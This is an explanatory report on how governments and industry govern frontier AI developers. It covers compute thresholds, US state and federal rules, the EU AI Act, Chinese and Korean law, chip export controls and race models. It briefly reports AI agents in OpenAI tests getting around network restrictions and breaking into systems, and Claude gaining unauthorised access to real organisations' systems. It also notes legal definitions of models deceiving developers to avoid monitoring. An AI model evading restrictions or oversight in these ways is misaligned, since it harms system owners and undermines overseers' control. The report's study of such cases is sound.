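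The leading developers clearly had enough chips to train 30 models using 10²⁶ FLOP each by the start of 2027. It is harder to establish whether they did, since they also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so training one such model in that time takes roughly 29,000 H100s. That was less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and about 5% of xAI's.

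Passing a fixed threshold is also much easier than staying near the frontier. In Epoch AI's main projection, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only 11 notable models released that year use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. In the conservative version, where only one or two developers keep up the necessary investment, those 11 models fall to three.

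## Which governments can regulate these developers?

The United States and China have the most authority over frontier developers, because nearly all of them are based there. The European Union has the most demanding law that also covers developers based elsewhere. Most other governments have little direct power over how a foreign company trains its models.

A government can get authority over a developer in three ways. If the developer has offices, staff or machines in the territory, officials can inspect them and courts can collect fines. If it offers its models to people there, the government can set conditions for doing so. And if it needs something the government controls, such as advanced chips, the government can withhold it.

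### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They place extra duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

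The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also covers a developer that has only begun a training run of that size, so some duties can apply before the model exists.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow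 it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The other two laws copy most of this. The differences shown in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
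|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |
| Registration of large developers | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Legislators weakened the first two laws before they took effect. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's original penalties were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes, so the publicity around a violation would probably worry it more than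 the fine. California's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has duties but faces no stated fine for ignoring them.

Many leading American developers are based in California, but none of the most prominent is based in New York or Illinois. Those two states have power over developers mainly because people and businesses there use the models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that all three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible in the state, wherever it is based. This is consistent with California's SB 53, which states no territorial limit, and with New York's law, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

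The federal government could override these laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, but that December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that an agency could override state laws without clear authority from Congress. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

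### Federal bills pending in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers to have a frontier model tested or approved before release. A 2026 executive order invites them to submit models for government testing but explicitly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models it covers. The government has also relied on promises from developers. For example, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

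*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, which none of the three state laws provides.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
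| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the government's testing centre, CAISI, require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which they think amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would also apply before a company uses a model internally. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Maloy, Jacobs and Beyer had published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

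The MONITOR Act may change less than it appears to. Hashim and colleagues write that its approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary scheme is not entirely voluntary in practice.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a reversal for the FRONTIER Act. Its original version, introduced in July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

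### China's rules for its own developers

China mainly regulates what AI services show the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers such a service to people in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, including almost any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

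A technical standard published in 2024 explains how a company should test its model. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to material that undermines state power. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. But it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

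The measures have no compute threshold. They apply to a small public chatbot but not to a very large model that a company uses only for its own research. California's law does not cover small models, but it does cover internal use of large ones.

Rules that Chinese regulators finalised in March 2025 also require providers to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. None of these rules was designed to control what happens when a Chinese company publishes weights for foreigners to download. The export controls that the government proposed in October 2026 would address that more directly. China's authority over its developers also extends well beyond AI law, as the travel limits on their staff and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus show.

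### The European Union's duties for foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. Selling access through an API counts, and so does publishing weights that people in the EU can download. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. These criteria are only indicative, since a model that exceeds the compute threshold but does one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify.

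Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had four main duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose AI models based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

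The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and a provider can argue that its model should not count. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one the American states use, so its strictest rules cover considerably more models.

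Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the EU AI Act, which requires developers to report to regulators, with California's SB 53, which requires them to report to the public. This is broadly right for safety information, but the EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which SB 53 does not.

### Who signed the code of practice, and who enforces the law

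Companies can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to prove that they do.

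The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

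Whether the Commission will use these powers against large American companies depends on politics as well as law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. Leicht also argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and companies use models.

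Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement over whether EU rules will change models sold elsewhere. The EU's data-protection law affected companies' practices abroad because they rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no reason to run a weaker version for other customers. Some argue that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for the EU. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both views are probably right, but about different duties. A training-data summary is cheap to produce for one market, but a developer that makes a model safer during training has little reason to sell the less safe version elsewhere.

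### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in the country. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. If a model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train and meets further conditions about its sophistication and possible harm, its developer must also assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

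South Korean developers are unlikely to reach that figure soon. The government was due to provide each team in its model competition with a thousand Nvidia B200 chips. In six months at 40% of their top speed, these could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the threshold. The safety duties therefore apply mainly to American companies for now.

South Korea claims broad legal authority over foreign developers but has chosen weak means of enforcing it. Large foreign providers without a South Korean office must appoint a local representative. A provider counts as large if, for instance, it averages a million South Korean users a day. The fine for not appointing a representative is at most 30 million won (about $22,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

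The United Kingdom's Parliament could impose duties on Google DeepMind, and its courts could enforce them, because the company has its headquarters and many of its staff in London. The government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has relied mainly on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. Existing laws on data protection, online safety and competition still apply. A 2021 law also lets ministers block the sale of a British AI company on national security grounds, but Google had bought DeepMind seven years earlier.

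Other governments without a frontier developer rarely impose duties on those who build models. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required a model developer to evaluate its model. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of an AI system as its capabilities, so authorities usually can't act until someone has misused it.

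### American export controls on chips

The United States can influence foreign developers that it cannot inspect or fine, because they want Nvidia's chips. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but American rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Since 2023, they have also needed one to sell these chips in most other countries to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

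The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Controls generally start at a score of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000.

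US export policy has changed repeatedly. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule from the last days of the Biden presidency that would have limited chip sales to most countries and controlled exports of the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, while the B200 meets neither.

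Sellers can get such a licence only if they send China no more than half as many of a given chip as they sell in the United States, a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first, and the buyer shows that it will prevent military use. The US government also takes 25% of the chips' value through a tariff. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips to support domestic suppliers. If those suppliers improve, American controls will have less effect.

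Renting chips abroad is the largest exception to American export controls. When a Chinese company uses a chip in a Malaysian or Thai data centre over the internet, nobody exports the chip, so the usual licence requirement doesn't apply. American officials warned in 2025 that a cloud company might still need a licence if it knew that the customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the government control remote access more generally. Chinese companies were still looking for chips to rent abroad in November, so any restrictions in force by then had not ended the practice.

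Smuggling is the other main gap. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Export controls mostly affect how much computing power a developer has, and do not require it to test models or report accidents. Export licences can carry wider conditions, however. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. The government could in principle require safety testing in the same way, but only of buyers with no good alternative.

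The United States also needs other countries' help. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced lithography machines and has never allowed it to sell them to China. According to Stanford HAI, several countries signed the American-led Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply of chips and other AI hardware in December 2025. China's control of gallium gives it similar power over chipmakers in other countries.

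### Who is responsible for a consortium's model?

Most of these laws are written for models trained by one company. BigScience had hundreds of contributors and no legal identity of its own, so a regulator would first have to decide whom to contact.

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has several people or organisations develop a model and then places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. Uploading a model to a platform such as Hugging Face does not make the platform its provider.

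But Hugging Face's staff also managed BigScience, so the company would be the most likely provider if BLOOM came out today. GENCI and IDRIS, the French bodies that supplied the supercomputer, would be less likely, because supplying computers is different from coordinating the work. The individual volunteers would probably have no duties under these rules.

BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it would count as a general-purpose model but fall far below the threshold for systemic risk. Its provider could then use the Act's open-source exemption, which removes the duties to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model and appoint an EU representative. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. BigScience documented its data so thoroughly that the summary would be easy to write.

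To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and may not charge for the model. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. The guidelines allow some proportionate limits for safety, but BLOOM's ban on uses such as medical advice, which contributors wanted in order to prevent misuse, may be too broad. If so, the provider would have all the ordinary duties.

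### Three developers under these laws

The table applies the rules to Anthropic, to DeepSeek when it releases open weights, and to a consortium that trains a model the size of BLOOM. Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute, but its best models have very probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's last model with well-documented training compute is V3, from December 2024. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A later model would need three times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and thirty times as much to reach California's.

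| Authority | Anthropic | DeepSeek, open weights | Consortium like BigScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | All duties and penalties | None below 10²⁶ FLOP; above it, reports on models and incidents, with further duties if revenue passes $500 million | None; the model has about 1/250 of the threshold compute |
| New York and Illinois | All duties from 2027, except that Illinois requires a safety framework and audits only from 2028 | As in California, if people there can use the model | None |
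| China | Little effect, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there | Registration, content tests and labelling for its public chatbot; officials can also restrict releases and staff travel | None unless someone uses the model to offer a public service there |
| European Union | All duties, including those for systemic risk; signed the code | Copyright policy and data summary if the licence qualifies; all duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary, usually from the coordinator; more if the licence fails the test |
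| South Korea | User notices and labels; probably safety duties | User notices and labels for its app; a local representative if it is large enough | Generally none for the model itself |
| United Kingdom | General laws and voluntary testing | General laws, mainly for its app | General laws |
| American chip controls | No licence needed for chips in the United States | Licence needed to buy controlled chips; renting abroad is mostly possible | No licence needed for a French supercomputer |

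DeepSeek could meet California's $500 million revenue test before its own sales reach that amount, because the state includes companies under common control and so could count revenue from High-Flyer, the founder's hedge fund. New York might treat a very large academic consortium differently. BillTrack50's summary of an Assembly version of the RAISE amendment describes exemptions for universities doing academic research and for Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. A group that included companies, as BigScience did, might not qualify.

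### Weights that people have already downloaded

A government can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. If the European Commission found a serious danger in an open-weight model, it could have the provider withdraw it and ask platforms in the EU to remove it. People who already had the file could keep running it, fine-tune it to remove its safeguards or send it to others. Testing before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models than for models that a company runs on its own machines and can change or switch off.

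Legal responsibility for a model doesn't pass easily to companies that host, modify or build on it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that under New York's law, a business that only hosts a model or builds on it is not a frontier developer. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model the size of BLOOM, that would be about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so it generally wouldn't make a company a provider.

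Governments can still regulate how banks, hospitals and other organisations use downloaded models. That does little about a criminal who runs one at home.

### Foreign companies with nothing to seize

Collecting a fine from a company is difficult if it has no money, staff or property in the country. Courts generally don't collect fines for foreign regulators. For example, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI a total of about €100 million between 2022 and 2024, but it had no office in the EU and maintained that EU law didn't apply to it. Dutch officials considered holding its directors personally liable because the earlier fines had not changed its behaviour.

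DeepSeek gave a similar answer in January 2025, when Italy's data-protection authority asked how it handled personal information. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, appointed a local representative, changed its privacy policy and restored downloads in April. A government can put pressure on a foreign developer that wants local users, particularly through Apple and Google, which control the main app stores. This pressure applies to the app and website, but people in both countries could still download DeepSeek's weights.

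The EU's requirement for a local representative is meant to give regulators someone to hold responsible. But open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt, which leaves the Commission without a local contact for some of the developers that are hardest to reach.

### Developers below the thresholds

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate its compute before training begins. But compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. At the estimated rates of progress cited by Epoch AI, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, which is well below the American threshold and possibly below the EU's. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed.

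California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also impose duties on universities and small companies whose models pose little danger. The EU can designate individual models, which avoids some of this problem if officials learn about a dangerous model before many people have downloaded it.

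## Does having few developers make coordination on safety easier?

Having few frontier developers makes a safety agreement easier to negotiate, but it has not been enough to make them accept burdensome limits. The leading American companies have made several joint promises since 2023 and have mostly kept the less demanding ones. By early December 2026, no group of competitors had announced a binding agreement to slow down together.

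### Why small numbers should help

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit every member. Each member gets a larger share of the benefit, and the others notice if that member doesn't contribute.

Three developers can settle an agreement in one meeting, and only three pairs of companies have to trust each other, compared with 190 pairs among twenty developers. A small group can also respond more effectively to a broken promise. If one of three companies drops an expensive precaution, the other two can tell customers and governments, or threaten to drop theirs as well.

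It is harder for developers to observe one another. Outsiders can photograph a data centre but can't see what its computers are doing, and even insiders miss things. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A competitor that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing about this for two months. The disclosure did help, because Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

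### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a more formal reason to prefer few competitors. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

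The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ on average. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

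s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en

With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, both teams in a two-team race choose complete safety. In a race of three, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.67, which gives a 33% risk of disaster. In a race of five, each chooses s = 0.4, which gives a 60% risk. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

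The risk also depends on what teams know. If they know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it can choose s = 0.4 and still win. The runner-up could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make the attempt worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to try.

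The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with e = 0.5. A higher µ means that skill matters more to the result and skipping precautions matters less.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

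When every team knows every team's capability, adding a team always raises the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a team raises the risk only once there are enough teams, which at µ = 5 means more than ten. More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

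### What the model implies for promises

Five teams with µ = 1, e = 0.5 and no knowledge of capabilities would each expect a result worth 0.24 without an agreement, and 0.6 if they all chose complete safety. But a team that secretly cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 30% and its expected result to 0.62. With only two teams, the same cut would lower the cheating team's expected result from 0.75 to 0.74. In this example, two teams can rely on each other's self-interest to keep an agreement, but five need some way to check each other's safety.

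In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is. This is a reason to limit information about capability, but checking whether a team has kept a safety promise requires information about its precautions. An evaluator who inspects a company's safeguards without publishing its technical progress would provide that information while revealing little about the company's capability.

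The model's teams choose once and one of them wins everything, while real developers release several AI models a year and can respond to a competitor's behaviour in the next release. The model also assumes that safety always puts a team at a disadvantage. A commenter on LessWrong objects that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. This is true of faults that customers notice, such as deleting the wrong files, but less so of dangerous faults that appear only rarely.

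*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a longer contest in which teams copy successful strategies. When a team can reach dominance quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense. When dominance takes longer, society would sometimes benefit from more risk-taking. Whether a safety agreement does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how soon a team could reach dominance, and developers disagree about that.

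### Who has promised what

The widest agreement is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Magic, Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define what level of severe risk was intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

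| Country | Signatories | Had published a framework by spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 9 of 11 |
| China | Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | 1 of 1 |
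| France | Mistral | 0 of 1 |

The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and more practical. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its six members, all American, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and do safety research. These commitments resemble the Seoul ones but don't require a company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that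 does include such limits.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document with Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

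- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

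### Have developers kept their promises?

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by spring 2025, according to a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies closest to the frontier. The three Chinese signatories had published nothing comparable.

Publishing a framework is easier than following one. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had honoured them, and the commitments are worded loosely enough that both sides could make a case.

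Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest, particularly on security, where there are good reasons to keep details private. Keeping them private is also a problem for an agreement between developers, because competitors can't rely on precautions they can't see.

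Some promises also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from falling behind a careless competitor, but one company's lack of safeguards could lead others to weaken theirs.

No company is publicly known to have abandoned a finished frontier model because the Seoul commitments required it. The commitments may still have had an effect, since a company might quietly change a model before it reaches the risk threshold. Most of the available evidence is about whether companies published documents, which was the easiest commitment to keep.

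### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

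Having so few leading developers helped here. Leaders of three of Anthropic's main competitors publicly answered Amodei's proposal the day he made it. But they agreed mostly on a general direction, and the only specific commitment was access for evaluators.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and outlines a law with mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies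 are rarely more than a few months apart.

As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei would like a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before a company uses it to build the next.

Forecasters have estimated how much these measures would delay advanced AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

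| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

The estimates are uncertain, and they aren't independent because both analyses use the same model. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. Still, delays this short have a plausible explanation. Anthropic's other research continues while it postpones a training run, and during a waiting period its researchers can use the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse. The figure also doesn't measure the better security that Anthropic mainly wanted from the six weeks, which could be worth having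 even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

Critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

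Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement is therefore more about how much time safety work needs and whether the Chinese government would make a deal than about whether Anthropic's delay was useful.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

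OpenAI suggests perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers already calculate perplexity during training, so a limit on it would take little extra work to apply.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit during pretraining and then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore affect developers'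 methods more than their pace.

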